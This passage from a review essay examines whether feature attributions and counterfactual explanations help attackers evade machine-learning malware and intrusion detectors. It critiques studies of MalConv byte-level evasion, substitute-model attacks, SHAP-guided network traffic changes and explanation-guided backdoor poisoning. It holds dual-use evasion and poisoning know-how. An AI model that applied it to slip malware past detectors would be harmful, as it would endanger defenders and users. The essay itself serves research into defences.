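$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial A} = 2, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial B} = 4(1 - C), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial C} = 4(1 - B)$$

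With all three features present, the gradient is 2 for A and 0 for B and C. The gradient correctly identifies A, which the attribution did not, but it does not show that removing B and C together would lower the score by 4.

That blind spot comes from measuring the model's behavior only near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that gradients reliably show whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change, and in their experiments on tabular data, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing. But changes to a real program are often large, and tree ensembles have no useful gradients.

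A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have flipped the decision. Vadillo and colleagues give the example of telling a rejected loan applicant that a higher income would have led to approval. For both invented detectors, the shortest counterfactual is "without A, there would have been no alert". The attacker doesn't need to know the score or the threshold, or account for overlap, because whoever computed the counterfactual has already checked that the change works on the detector. If the attacker has to keep A, a search that leaves A unchanged would return "without B and C".

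Counterfactuals for realistic detectors can also change only a few features. *Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* (2026) describes an intrusion detector for networked medical devices. In one example, changing 4 of 61 features made the detector classify an attack as benign. In another, on different data, it took changes to 5 of 16 features.

Defenders value counterfactuals because they suggest actions, and attackers benefit from them for the same reason. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) points out that attributions usually only rank features, and proposes turning counterfactuals into rules for blocking attacks. Each counterfactual also gives an attacker another labelled input close to the detector's decision boundary. Nadeem and colleagues describe work by Kuppa and colleagues in which an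 attacker used counterfactuals to train a better copy of a detector.

However, a single counterfactual doesn't always reveal more than an attribution, because it may include unnecessary changes. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with five changed features. The model gives a positive decision when the first feature is present along with either the second feature or both the third and fourth. Changing the first alone would flip the decision, and the fifth has no effect, but the counterfactual lists all five. The Shapley values for the same change are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0, which distinguish the four features that affect the decision from the one that doesn't.

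Albini and colleagues calculated those values from the model's yes-or-no decision instead of its score. With the all-absent baseline, the same calculation for the two invented detectors gives 2/3 to A and 1/6 each to B and C. The detectors make the same decisions, so their attributions are now identical, and A ranks first for both. An attribution of the decision can therefore be more useful to an attacker than an attribution of the score.

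Suggested changes also can't always be relied on. Nadeem and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that if a method's explanations are robust, meaning they change little between similar inputs, its suggested changes won't flip the decision for some inputs. Those inputs may never occur in practice. Offering several different counterfactuals reduces the problem but also gives an attacker more options.

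Explanations can also list the feature values that keep an alert in place. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, compared SHAP with a logic-based method that finds minimal sets of feature values that guarantee the detector's decision. For both invented detectors, the minimal sets are A with B and A with C. An attacker has to break every set, either by removing A or by removing both B and C, so the complete list reveals every possible evasion, but a single set gives only part of the answer. On alerts from three collections of 5G traffic, they found that SHAP and the logic-based method selected substantially different features, although the logic-based explanations included all of SHAP's top-ranked ones.

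An attacker who can test changes directly may not need these explanations. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs to see how it responds. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model responds to a 5% change in ten features. The test finds over 90% of real responses and no false ones, provided there is a limit on how steeply the model's score can change. An attacker can easily do that many runs on their own computer, but so many would be conspicuous on someone else's detector, so explanations are most useful to attackers who get few attempts.

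### Features that the attacker can't freely change

Attackers can't change some features because the malware needs them. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) assumes that attackers can increase feature values but can't decrease them without breaking the file. This assumption is stricter than Rosenberg and colleagues' view that attackers can modify some existing features with enough care, but it is a reasonable approximation for many features because adding something to a program is usually safer than removing something.

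If attackers can only add features, an attribution may not show them which missing feature would lower the score. Suppose the additive detector has a fourth feature, D, which is common in benign software and lowers the score by 3. The malicious program doesn't have D, and neither does the all-absent baseline, so D gets an attribution of zero. Yet adding D would lower the score from 7 to 4 and clear the alert. If the baseline program had D, the attribution would be +3, because lacking D raises the malicious program's score relative to the baseline. Attributions are therefore more informative to attackers who can only add features when the baseline represents benign software.

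Changing one feature can also change others, and these side effects can cancel the benefit. If the only way to remove A from the malicious program introduced another feature worth 2 points, the score would fall from 7 to 6 instead of 4, and the alert would stay on. The attacker could not tell this from the attribution.

Protocol rules and simple arithmetic also link the features of network traffic. El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much such rules hinder an attack that follows the gradient in repeated small steps. When the attack could move each feature by up to a tenth of its range, it succeeded 74.6% of the time. After they corrected the altered feature lists to obey the rules, the success rate fell to 58.8%. The rules could hinder a real attacker more than this, because a list that obeys them may still not match any traffic that a real attack could produce. They could also hinder an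 attacker less, because the lists were corrected only after the attack had finished, and an attacker who followed the rules from the start might find changes that obey them and still evade detection.

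## What have experiments on Windows malware detectors shown?

In 2019 and 2020, researchers first tested whether attributions help attackers evade Windows malware detectors, and later experiments follow a similar design. The attribution guides one decision, such as which feature to change or where in a file to make the change, and a separate procedure works out the change. A high evasion rate may therefore be due more to that procedure than to the attribution. Testing this requires running the same attack with the decision made another way, and only some of the experiments included this comparison.

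### A network that relied on file headers

By 2018, researchers knew that MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, was easy to fool. Several attacks evaded it by adding carefully chosen bytes to unused parts of a file. In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) tried to explain why these attacks worked.

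One experiment applied integrated gradients to a version of MalConv that reads the first megabyte of a file. The method needs a reference input that gets no response from the detector. MalConv gave a file full of zeros a 20% chance of being malicious, so the experiment used an empty file instead. It then added up the attributions of the bytes in each part of a malicious program.

The headers had more influence than the code. Some of the attribution went to a part of the header left over from DOS, the operating system that preceded Windows. Modern Windows ignores nearly all of it, and its contents are much the same in every program, so they reveal little about whether a program is malicious. Raff and colleagues had likewise found that most of the byte sequences behind MalConv's classifications were in the PE header.

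Demetrio and colleagues concluded that MalConv had learned accidental differences between the benign and malicious files in its training data, and nothing meaningful from the code and data sections. The second claim goes too far, because in their own analysis the code section strongly affected the verdict. The attributions they published also seem to come from a single program.

The empty reference file also complicates the interpretation. A byte that is identical in every program is missing from the empty file, so it can receive a large attribution even though it can't help the detector tell malware from benign software. But if the byte never varies in the training data, training doesn't limit how much the network's output changes when that byte is altered. This may be why the header was a good place to attack.

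Their attack used the attribution to choose which part of the file to change and the network's gradients to choose the new values. It changed only a few dozen bytes in each program, and because Windows ignores those bytes, the programs should have kept working. Of 60 malicious programs, 52 evaded MalConv. With so few programs tested, the evasion rate for similar malware could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 93%.

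The attribution pointed to a real weakness, but the experiment doesn't establish how much it helped, because Demetrio and colleagues didn't try changing the same number of bytes elsewhere in the same programs. Kolosnjaji and colleagues, who published one of the 2018 attacks, had already noticed that MalConv gives more weight to the beginning of a file, so an attacker might have started there anyway. The attack also needed white-box access, and defenders could block it easily because, as Demetrio and colleagues point out, anyone can replace the altered part of the header with a normal one.

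### Explanations from a substitute model

Rosenberg and colleagues studied an attacker with much less access, who could see only the verdicts of the target, the EMBER tree ensemble. To obtain attributions, the attacker trained a substitute model, a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units, and explained its predictions instead. The attacker then picked high-ranking features that were easy to change and tried preset values for them until the target classified the file as benign.

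This can only work if the two detectors rely on similar features, which Rosenberg and colleagues call "transferability of explainability". They tested it with three levels of knowledge:

- **Same data and features.** The substitute had the target's training files and its full list of 2,381 features, and differed only in the type of model.
- **Different data.** The attacker and the defender each trained on 300,000 files, with none in common.
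- **Different data and features.** Each side also used a different random selection of 1,190 features. The two selections had 32% of the full list in common. (Two independent random halves should share about 25%, so the selection may not have been as simple as they describe.)

They measured the agreement between feature rankings with Kendall's tau, which is based on pairs of features. Two rankings agree on a pair if both place the same feature higher. If they agree on $P$ pairs and disagree on $Q$, then

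$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}}$$

where $T$ counts the pairs that are tied only in one ranking and $U$ the pairs that are tied only in the other. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, opposite rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. For example, the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is 1/3.

For SHAP, tau was 0.989 with the same data and features, 0.889 with different data, and 0.682 with different data and features. If there are no ties, 0.682 means the two rankings agree on about 84% of pairs. A weighted version of tau, in which the top of the ranking counts for more, stayed above 0.93 throughout. Integrated gradients and two related methods gave similar results, while random rankings had almost no agreement.

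These numbers are surprisingly high for such different detectors. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found much less agreement on network traffic, though partly because they also compared different explanation methods. Rosenberg and colleagues also don't explain how they applied integrated gradients to the target, a tree ensemble with no useful gradients.

Some of the agreement may be automatic. The researchers gave integrated gradients a reference input of all zeros, so a feature whose value is zero gets an attribution of exactly zero, however the detector uses it. More than 1,400 of EMBER's features are hashed slots for imported and exported functions, and a program can leave many of them empty. Ranking features by the size of their attributions therefore puts the empty slots at the bottom for every detector.

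Suppose that 1,000 of the 2,381 features are nonzero, and that two detectors rank those 1,000 in completely unrelated orders. They agree on only half of the 499,500 pairs within that group, which contribute nothing to $P - Q$. But they agree on all 1,381,000 pairs that combine a nonzero feature with a zero one. Pairs of zero features are tied in both rankings and don't count, so

$$\tau = \frac{1{,}381{,}000}{1{,}381{,}000 + 499{,}500} \approx 0.73$$

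That is higher than the 0.660 that Rosenberg and colleagues measured for integrated gradients with different data and features. Comparing the result with random rankings doesn't reveal the problem, because a random ranking scatters the empty features everywhere. The calculation assumes that the network received raw feature values, and it may not apply to SHAP, because Rosenberg and colleagues don't describe the background data they used for it. Even so, a high tau is weak evidence that two detectors agree about the features an attacker would want to change.

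### How much did the ranking help?

The evasion rates are a more direct test. Rosenberg and colleagues ran the attack with each explanation method and with a random ranking of the features:

| Attacker's knowledge | Evasion rate, SHAP | Evasion rate, random | Features changed, SHAP | Features changed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data and features | 37.66% | 36.36% | 3.47 | 4.10 |
| Different data | 35.06% | 11.54% | 3.79 | 3.63 |
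| Different data and features | 34.42% | 0.11% | 3.87 | 7.91 |

With the same data and features, SHAP raised the evasion rate by only 1.3 percentage points but reduced the average number of changes by 15%. One would expect this if the attack works through a short list of easy changes. A good ranking puts the effective changes first, but an attacker who tries the whole list will reach them whatever the order. The changes available on the list would then limit the evasion rate. Even with SHAP, about 62% of the malicious files were still detected.

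When only the training data differed, the evasion rate with random ranking fell from 36.36% to 11.54%. Rosenberg and colleagues give no reason for this drop. By the same reasoning, random ranking should have done nearly as well as SHAP, because the target had the same features as before and the attacker could make the same changes. When the features differed too, the rate with random ranking fell to 0.11%. The researchers interpret the gap between SHAP and random ranking as showing how valuable explanations are to attackers who know little about their target.

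Changing a feature that the target doesn't use achieves nothing, but such wasted changes can explain only part of that last drop. The target and the substitute share 32% of the full list, or about 762 features, which is 64% of the substitute's 1,190. So about two in three features picked at random from the substitute's list would still affect the target, or one in three if the random ranking covered the full list. Either share is too high for wasted changes alone to explain a hundredfold drop in the evasion rate.

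The evasion rate of the attacker who used SHAP fell by less than one point, and the average number of changes rose only from 3.79 to 3.87. Wasted changes should have hurt this attacker too, because attributions computed on the substitute can't show which features the target lacks.

The quality of the substitute alone can't explain why only one attacker failed, because both attackers had the same substitute. A less accurate substitute is still a worse guide to the target, and this one's accuracy was 95.55% with the same data and features but 88.94% with different data and features.

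The most plausible explanations involve the random ranking. Rosenberg and colleagues don't report how many random rankings they drew. If they drew just one for each level of knowledge, the few effective features may have come early or late by chance. In their attack, a person also picks out the features that are easy to change. If they applied this step to the SHAP rankings but not to the random ones, the comparison partly measures that person's judgement. Either explanation would fit the odd pattern in the number of changes, which fell from 4.10 to 3.63 and then rose to 7.91.

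The 34-point gap is therefore poor evidence that explanations add 34 points to an attacker's evasion rate. Random ranking is also an unrealistically weak alternative, because an attacker who has trained a substitute can try each easy change on it and see how far the score falls. This needs no attributions, and it can work better than following them when features overlap. A comparison with such an attacker would show what the explanation contributes, but Rosenberg and colleagues didn't make one. Their results also don't measure the harm of releasing explanations, since the attributions came from the attacker's own model.

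They did compare their attack with a 2018 attack by Anderson and colleagues, which used no attributions. Instead, software learned through repeated attempts which changes to make to a file. Its evasion rate against the same kind of detector was under 25%, compared with 37% for theirs. But the two attacks made different kinds of changes and assumed the attacker had different knowledge, so the attributions may not explain the difference.

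The choice of explanation method hardly mattered. With different data and features, evasion rates ranged from 34.01% to 34.42% across the four methods. Warnecke and colleagues, by contrast, had found a large gap between integrated gradients and SHAP on PDF documents. The methods may have performed alike here because their rankings could not differ much when the attacker could change so few features.

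It is also unclear whether the changed files still run. Rosenberg and colleagues describe them as runnable malware and explain why Windows should tolerate each kind of change, but they don't report running any of them.

### Choosing where in a file to make changes

In *Explainability Guided Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Malware Detectors* (2024), Aryal, Gupta and colleagues also attacked MalConv, using a more detailed version of Demetrio and colleagues' idea. They thought that earlier study focused too much on headers and described Rosenberg and colleagues' attack as limited to feature space. Their own attack used SHAP to choose a location to modify anywhere in the file.

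The researchers trained a copy of MalConv on 5,000 malicious files and an unstated number of benign ones, and it reached 96% accuracy. They used Deep SHAP to compute an attribution for every byte in 500 malicious programs, then added up the attributions for each region of each file. They then changed up to 4,096 bytes in one region at a time. As in the 2019 attack, they chose the new values using the network's gradients, which require white-box access. They did not use SHAP for this step.

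The highest evasion rate, 75.64%, came from overwriting a header that Windows needs to load the program. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the file. The rate therefore measures how strongly their network reacts to that header, but it doesn't count as evasion in the usual sense because a program that can't load can't do any harm. Among the changes designed to keep programs working, the highest rate was 42.81%, for changes in the read-only data section, and the lowest was about 7%, for changes at the end of the file.

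Changing the header left over from DOS also worked for only 8% to 9% of programs. In Demetrio and colleagues' experiment it worked for 52 of 60, even though both attacks used gradients on a version of MalConv. The two networks had different training data and input lengths, and the attackers used different malware. An attacker who relied on the 2019 explanation would have failed most of the time against the 2024 network. Computing attributions on the 2024 network would have given the attacker a reason to avoid the header, because its attributions were among the smallest of any region.

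#### Size and sign

Aryal and colleagues found that the evasion rate was related to the size of a region's attribution but not to its sign. Attacking a region that pushed the score towards "benign" could work as well as attacking one that pushed it towards "malicious". In their published averages for twelve regions, evasion rate has a rank correlation of 0.57 with the average size of the attribution and −0.08 with the signed average.

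A correlation of 0.57 across twelve regions is at best weak evidence that attribution and evasion are related. Aryal and colleagues' graph of the relationship makes it look stronger because they divided both the attribution and the evasion rate by the number of bytes changed. This makes both measures high for regions with few bytes and low for regions with many, which would create a correlation even if attributions had nothing to do with evasion.

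The sign of a region's attribution might not matter because the attack replaces the region's bytes with whatever lowers the score most. If the score depends strongly on a region, new content there can have a large effect, whether the old content looked malicious or benign. Sign would matter to an attacker who can only delete content, because deleting content that looks benign would raise the score.

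The choice of background data may also have made the signs less informative. Aryal and colleagues used 100 malicious files and no benign ones, so a positive attribution meant that the bytes made a program look more malicious than typical malware, and a negative one meant that they made it look less malicious. Most malware scores close to the maximum, so the positive and negative attributions had to nearly cancel out. With benign files as the background, the signs would have reflected what separates the program from harmless software, and they might have predicted evasion better. The experiment shows why Mohseni and colleagues want analysts to state the background data.

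#### Places within a section

In a second experiment, Aryal and colleagues divided the larger sections into parts of 4,096 bytes. They attacked the part with the largest total attribution, the part with the smallest, and whichever part came first:

| Section | Smallest attribution | First part | Largest attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 17.65% | 27.45% | 57.35% |
| Writable data | 10.16% | 31.25% | 35.94% |
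| Read-only data | 12.24% | 38.78% | 48.98% |
| Resources | 18.78% | 23.14% | 37.99% |

This is better evidence than the comparison between regions, because the attack changed parts of equal size within the same kind of section. The attack always worked best on the part with the largest attribution and worst on the part with the smallest. In code sections, the difference was almost 40 percentage points.

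Those 40 points overstate how much SHAP helps an attacker, because an attacker without it has no reason to pick the worst of the roughly 24 parts in an average code section. Aryal and colleagues claim a significant improvement over random locations, but their tables include no results for random placement. The closest substitute is the first part of the section, which an attacker might choose for convenience. Compared with that, SHAP added 30 points in code sections, 15 in resources, 10 in read-only data and 5 in writable data.

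Even these differences are uncertain. Aryal and colleagues don't state how many files they tested for each section, but the percentages for writable data would fit 46 evasions versus 40 out of 128 files, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first part of a section may also be unusually easy or hard to attack, so random placement could have done better or worse.

SHAP was also not compared with gradients, which the attacker already used to compute the new bytes and could have used to find where the score was most sensitive. With a private copy of the network, the attacker could also have tested every part in turn. SHAP may have saved some of that work without making any new evasions possible.

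#### Can one explanation serve for many files?

Aryal and colleagues concluded that computing one global explanation and applying it to every program doesn't work for attackers against MalConv. In one program, for example, the resources section pushed the score towards "malicious", although on average it pushed the other way. They argue that each program needs its own explanation because programs differ in the size and position of their sections.

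Their evidence is mostly about the sign of the attributions, which they also found to be unimportant for evasion. The sizes of the attributions may carry over better from one program to another. The correlation of 0.57 uses averages over many programs, so averages seem to give some information about which regions are worth attacking. The researchers did not compare attacks using a global explanation with attacks using local ones, which would have settled the question.

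### A transformer detector

Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs*, attacked a transformer that classifies a program from a short sequence of the functions it calls. With white-box access, they used integrated gradients to find the calls that counted towards a malicious verdict, then replaced them. In their conclusion they report a success rate of 94% on the larger of their two datasets, but the average over all samples was between 62% and 70%, depending on how many rounds the attack ran. The averages reach 85% to 97% only if samples in which no call had a positive attribution are left out. They altered the sequences without rebuilding any programs. They also didn't test replacing calls at random, and a detector that bases its verdict on 16 calls might be easy to fool that way too.

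### Explanation-guided poisoning

Attributions can also help an attacker poison a detector's training data. Security companies collect many of their training files from services where anyone can submit a file. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer et al., 2020) studies an attacker who submits benign files containing a hidden pattern. The files are correctly labelled benign, but a detector trained on them may learn to treat the pattern as a sign that a file is safe, and the attacker can later add it to malware. SHAP helps the attacker choose the pattern's features and their values. Severi and colleagues report high success rates in several scenarios, including some where the attacker knew little about the detector, and found the attack difficult to defend against completely. Such an attack would be more useful than evasion with a single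 file because the same pattern could hide many different malicious programs.

In a follow-up, *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026), Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues examined the trade-off between how well a pattern works and how easily defenders can find it. They altered 1% of the training data for tree ensembles. When they altered benign files that resembled malware, the most effective patterns made about 99% of previously detected malware look benign, but a standard filter for unusual data found nearly all of the altered files. Some less conspicuous patterns still worked over 90% of the time, and the filter found fewer than a third of the altered files. With randomly chosen benign files, no pattern succeeded more than 18% of the time on the newer of their two datasets. Every pattern used features selected with SHAP, so the experiment can't show how much that selection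 helped. The best method that also used SHAP to choose the features' values and the best that didn't both reached about 99%. Utomo and colleagues worked only in feature space and didn't build any working files.

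## What have experiments on network intrusion detectors shown?

Researchers have also used attributions to disguise network attacks, and they report higher evasion rates than in most of the Windows experiments. Some of these rates come from editing lists of features rather than sending altered traffic.

### What an attacker can change

An attacker on a network controls only one side of each connection, whereas someone who writes a malicious file controls every byte of it. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) therefore assumed that attackers can choose what their own computer sends and when, but not how the victim answers or how the protocol frames the exchange. Under this rule, attackers could control 42 of the 82 flow features in Zaro's data, although some of the 42, such as the overall byte rate, depend partly on the victim's replies.

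Traffic features also depend on one another. A flow's bytes per second must equal its total bytes divided by its duration, so an attacker who lengthens a connection changes at least two features. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, argue that changes which ignore these links are likely to look anomalous. They also criticise many papers that present attacks for not explaining how the altered traffic was kept realistic.

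Zaro tested how much the arithmetic links between features hinder an attacker. All the ordinary test flows obeyed eight arithmetic rules like the one for bytes per second, but after an attack had altered them, 74% to 93% broke at least one, depending on the attack. When Zaro reran the main attacks and recalculated the linked features after every step, the attacks worked about as well as before. El-Mahmoud and colleagues had found that correcting the flows made attacks noticeably less successful, but they made the corrections only after the attack had finished. Arithmetic links therefore probably do little to hinder an attacker who accounts for them from the start.

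### A 94% evasion rate from one change

In *When Explanations Help Attackers* (2026), Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues make the clearest claim that explanations help attackers evade network detectors. They used InSDN, a public dataset recorded on a virtual testbed for software-defined networking, in which central software controls how the network forwards traffic. Their detector is a convolutional neural network, which detects patterns among neighbouring inputs. To raise alerts early, it uses only the first ten packets of each flow, with six features per packet, for a total of 60 inputs. It had an F1 score of 99.96% on test data.

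Mangiacapre and colleagues computed SHAP values for 100 malicious flows that the network had classified correctly, and took the median for each input. One header field had the largest share of the attribution, more than 40% for every type of attack when added up over all ten packets. Its value in the fourth packet was the most important single input. Inputs from the seventh packet onwards had almost no influence.

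The attack changed the top-ranked input in whole-number steps until the verdict flipped or the value reached its limit. If that failed, it tried the second-ranked input instead, and then the third. Mangiacapre and colleagues ran it on the flows they had explained and on 100 different ones. In the second set, changing the top-ranked input made 94 flows look benign, and changing the other two inputs didn't work on the remaining six. When they instead changed up to three randomly chosen inputs in each flow, one at a time, 54% of the flows evaded detection.

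It is unclear whether the two rates come from the same flows. The 94% comes from the second set. Mangiacapre and colleagues write that the random test used the same 100 flows as the SHAP-guided attack, but that attack used both sets. The ambiguity probably matters little, because two random samples of 100 flows would normally differ by far less than 40 points.

The two attacks also had different rules. The random attack had three chances per flow, while the SHAP-guided attack got its 94% with one. If each random choice succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

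$$1-(1-p)^3 = 0.54 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.23$$

When each attack changes only one input, the comparison is therefore 94% against about 23%, which favors SHAP even more. Some of the gap may not come from SHAP, because the SHAP-guided attack also searched through an input's range of values, whereas the random attack seems to have made a single change to each input it chose.

Random choice is also a weak alternative, because the attacker could learn from the random tests. According to Mangiacapre and colleagues, 11 of the 60 inputs flipped the verdict every time the random attack changed them. The test made at most 300 attempts, or about five per input, so "every time" may mean only three or four times. Still, an attacker could use those attempts to list promising inputs without seeing any explanation, and that list largely matches SHAP's ranking. The version of SHAP used in the study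 needs access to the network's internals, and anyone with that access can run 300 tests in private.

SHAP's ranking also had errors that would have misled an attacker. The feature that records each packet's direction received 11% to 27% of the attribution, but changing it never flipped the verdict. Another header field received about 6% at most, yet changing it flipped the verdict every time in four of the ten packets. The invented detector with overlapping features had the same problem.

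Mangiacapre and colleagues changed recorded features rather than sending altered traffic. They kept values within the protocol's limits but don't mention restricting the changes to packets the attacker sent. Some of the highest success rates came from changing the second packet of a flow, which is usually the other machine's reply, so an attacker who opened the connection couldn't normally alter it. The 94% came from changing the fourth packet, which either side can send.

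### Did the network learn to recognise attacks or the testbed?

Mangiacapre and colleagues also looked at why the decisive input mattered so much. In most benign flows, the field in the fourth packet had the same value, a common default that the sending machine's software sets, and no malicious flow had that value. A plausible explanation is that the benign and malicious traffic came from machines with different default settings, and the network learned to tell the machines apart.

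On a real network, attackers may use machines with the same default settings as everyone else. A detector trained on such traffic couldn't rely on this field so heavily, and an attacker would have to find another weakness. The 94% therefore reflects how fragile this detector was, and explanations might help attackers much less against a detector that had learned to recognize malicious behavior. MalConv similarly depended on an obsolete file header in the early Windows experiment.

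Copying the common benign value didn't work, however. The attack had to raise the field well beyond it, to values that were presumably rare in the training data. The attribution alone would have shown an attacker which input mattered, but not that it needed such an unusual value, so the attacker would probably have tried the benign one first. Finding the right value took repeated tests on the detector. Defenders might also be able to catch such values with a simple rule.

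Shortcuts like this are a known risk with intrusion-detection data. Sánchez Collado (2026), in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, gives the example of training data in which most attacks come from one region of the network. A detector may then learn to recognise the region. An attacker who noticed this in the explanations could attack from somewhere else, though a developer who noticed it first could fix the data.

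CIC-IDS2017, the dataset with labelling errors that can give attacks away, also had errors in how packets were grouped into flows. According to Zaro, Engelen and colleagues documented both problems and released corrected data, and Lanvin and colleagues found that the errors substantially changed detectors' measured performance. Zaro still had to remove 384,774 of about 2.1 million flows from a corrected release because they were exact duplicates or were identical to flows with different labels.

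Splitting the data at random makes results look better still, because flows from the same attack, which are often nearly identical, can end up in both the training and test sets. With a random split, Zaro's four detectors caught at least 99.9% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. When Zaro trained three of them on earlier traffic and tested them on later traffic, the convolutional network's detection rate fell to 96.2%. The two tree ensembles stayed above 99%, but the false positive rate rose for all three, to between 1.4% and 1.6%.

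The results were much worse for unfamiliar attacks. Zaro removed one of six attack families from the training data at a time and tested the detectors on the missing family. The average detection rate was 76.2% for the better tree ensemble and 25.8% for the convolutional network. Kılıç and Şengül (2026) likewise say in *SHAP-Guided Feature Selection for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that near-perfect scores on single benchmarks are common, but that good performance across datasets is a mostly unsolved problem.

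These criticisms mainly concern other datasets, but they are a reason to distrust a score of 99.96% on InSDN. Mangiacapre and colleagues used an ordinary 70/30 split and don't mention keeping flows from the same attack on the same side of it. The explanation carried over to a second set of 100 flows, but these came from the same testbed, so the test doesn't show whether it would carry over to another network.

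### Changing live traffic

Okada and colleagues (2025) ran their attacks on a live network. ANR GRIFIN's *Article published in the International Journal of Information Security* (2025), a notice from the research project that hosted Satoshi Okada, describes their study as a black-box version of an attack the group published in 2024. The new attack used Kernel SHAP instead of integrated gradients, so it no longer needed the detector's internals, only its scores. Okada and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers often can't see those scores.

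The researchers computed SHAP values for malicious connections that the detector had missed, to find the features that made those connections look benign. They then plotted missed and detected connections together to see whether to raise or lower each feature, and checked which features could change without affecting many others. Finally, a person chose one feature and worked out how to change it in real traffic.

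Okada and colleagues tested small neural networks that had been trained on two public datasets and then fine-tuned on traffic from the researchers' own network of two virtual machines. They tried password guessing and an attack that injects a script into a web page, deliberately changing one feature in each case. 95.65% of the password-guessing traffic evaded one detector, and all the attack traffic evaded detection in the other three combinations of attack and detector. The altered attacks still worked, which makes this test much more realistic than editing recorded features.

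It is less clear that SHAP was responsible. Okada and colleagues didn't compare their choice of features with random choices or any other selection method. The features they changed in the four cases ranked first, third, first and fifth by SHAP. They didn't always use the top feature because a person ruled out those that an attacker couldn't easily change and chose from the rest by judgement. They chose the direction of each change by comparing missed and detected connections, which doesn't require SHAP. The same comparison might have identified the features too.

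The detectors may also have been unusually easy to fool. Much of their training on this network used a small amount of traffic between two machines, in which a single program did all the password guessing. If a detector learned to recognize a trait of that program's traffic rather than password guessing in general, changing that trait would hide nearly all the guessing. Mangiacapre and colleagues also point out that Okada and colleagues tested only a few types of attack.

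Chung and Han (2026), in *A DeepSHAP-based Adversarial Attack on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, assumed the attacker has much more access and made a more modest claim. Their attack follows a neural network's gradients, as many attacks do, but changes only the features that Deep SHAP ranks highest. Both steps require access to the internals of the neural network, which can be the target or a substitute. On X-IIoTID, a dataset of traffic from industrial devices, they describe the success rate as competitive with attacks that can change every feature. The main benefit was stealth, because the attack changed fewer features and the altered traffic was scored as less unusual by an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct normal data and can therefore flag unusual inputs.

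Any attack restricted to a few features changes fewer features, regardless of how it selects them. A useful comparison would be with an older attack described by Ennaji and colleagues, which selects a few features using the neural network's derivatives. Chung and Han's attacker already has everything needed to run it. Mangiacapre and colleagues also object that gradient-based attacks like this one often produce unrealistic traffic. Okada and colleagues therefore provide the best evidence that an attack designed with SHAP can work on a live network, while Chung and Han suggest that SHAP can make an attack less conspicuous in feature space.

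### Testing every alternative

Sánchez Collado made a better comparison on a detector that used only six features to monitor control traffic at an electrical substation testbed. Sánchez Collado changed each of the 15 possible pairs of features by the same amount and measured how far the detector's accuracy fell. Changing the pair that SHAP ranked highest reduced accuracy the most.

The results for all 15 pairs show that SHAP picked the best one in this case. But the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector and could easily have tested every pair without SHAP. Simpler measures of importance, built into the two models that Sánchez Collado attacked, had already ranked the same two features first. An explanation would save more work on a detector with many features. A detector with 82 features has 3,321 pairs, but nobody has shown that SHAP would find the best of those.

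Sánchez Collado also plotted the SHAP values of many inputs against the values of each feature, which showed whether high values tended to raise or lower the score. This gave some idea of which way to change each feature. In this respect, a global explanation can be more useful to an attacker than a local one.

However, the same change made some attacks easier to detect. Altering the top two features reduced a random forest's detection of denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system, from 94.8% to 1%, but raised its detection of data-modification attacks from 88.9% to 100%. Sánchez Collado, too, edited only recorded features.

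### How well do attacks work without explanations?

Zaro provides some of the most careful measurements of this, because none of its attacks used attributions. One changed the features in random order and kept each change that lowered the detector's score. Another, designed for tree ensembles, tested values on both sides of the trees' thresholds. Others followed a neural network's gradients. The table gives the lowest detection rate any of these attacks achieved, alongside the results for unfamiliar attack families. A moderate change can roughly double a typical feature, and a large one can multiply it by about five.

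| Detector | Unaltered attacks | Moderate changes | Large changes | Unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost trees | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 66.7% | 22.8% |

The attacks barely affected the two tree ensembles, and Zaro confirmed that this wasn't because the attacks were weak. For a sample of flows, an exact solver searched for any permitted combination of moderate changes that would evade the trees. It proved that none existed for at least 99.8% of the flows against the random forest, and for practically all of them against XGBoost. Within these limits, attributions give an attacker almost no help against the trees, because there are almost no successful changes to find.

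This conclusion depends on which features the attacker is allowed to change. Zaro suspects that the trees rely on features the attacker wasn't allowed to change, such as the victim's replies and certain packet markings, but didn't test this. Zaro's rule about which features can be changed may sometimes be too strict, because one of Okada and colleagues' successful changes involved a type of feature it excludes. If attackers can change some of the excluded features in practice, an attribution that identifies them could be valuable.

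The attacker could often evade the convolutional network without an explanation. With large changes, the attack that tried features in random order evaded detection 81% of the time, slightly more often than the best attack using the network's gradients (78%). However, it could need up to 168 queries of the detector's score for each flow, because it tried 42 features in two directions over two passes. An attribution might reduce this number considerably, but none of these experiments measured by how much.

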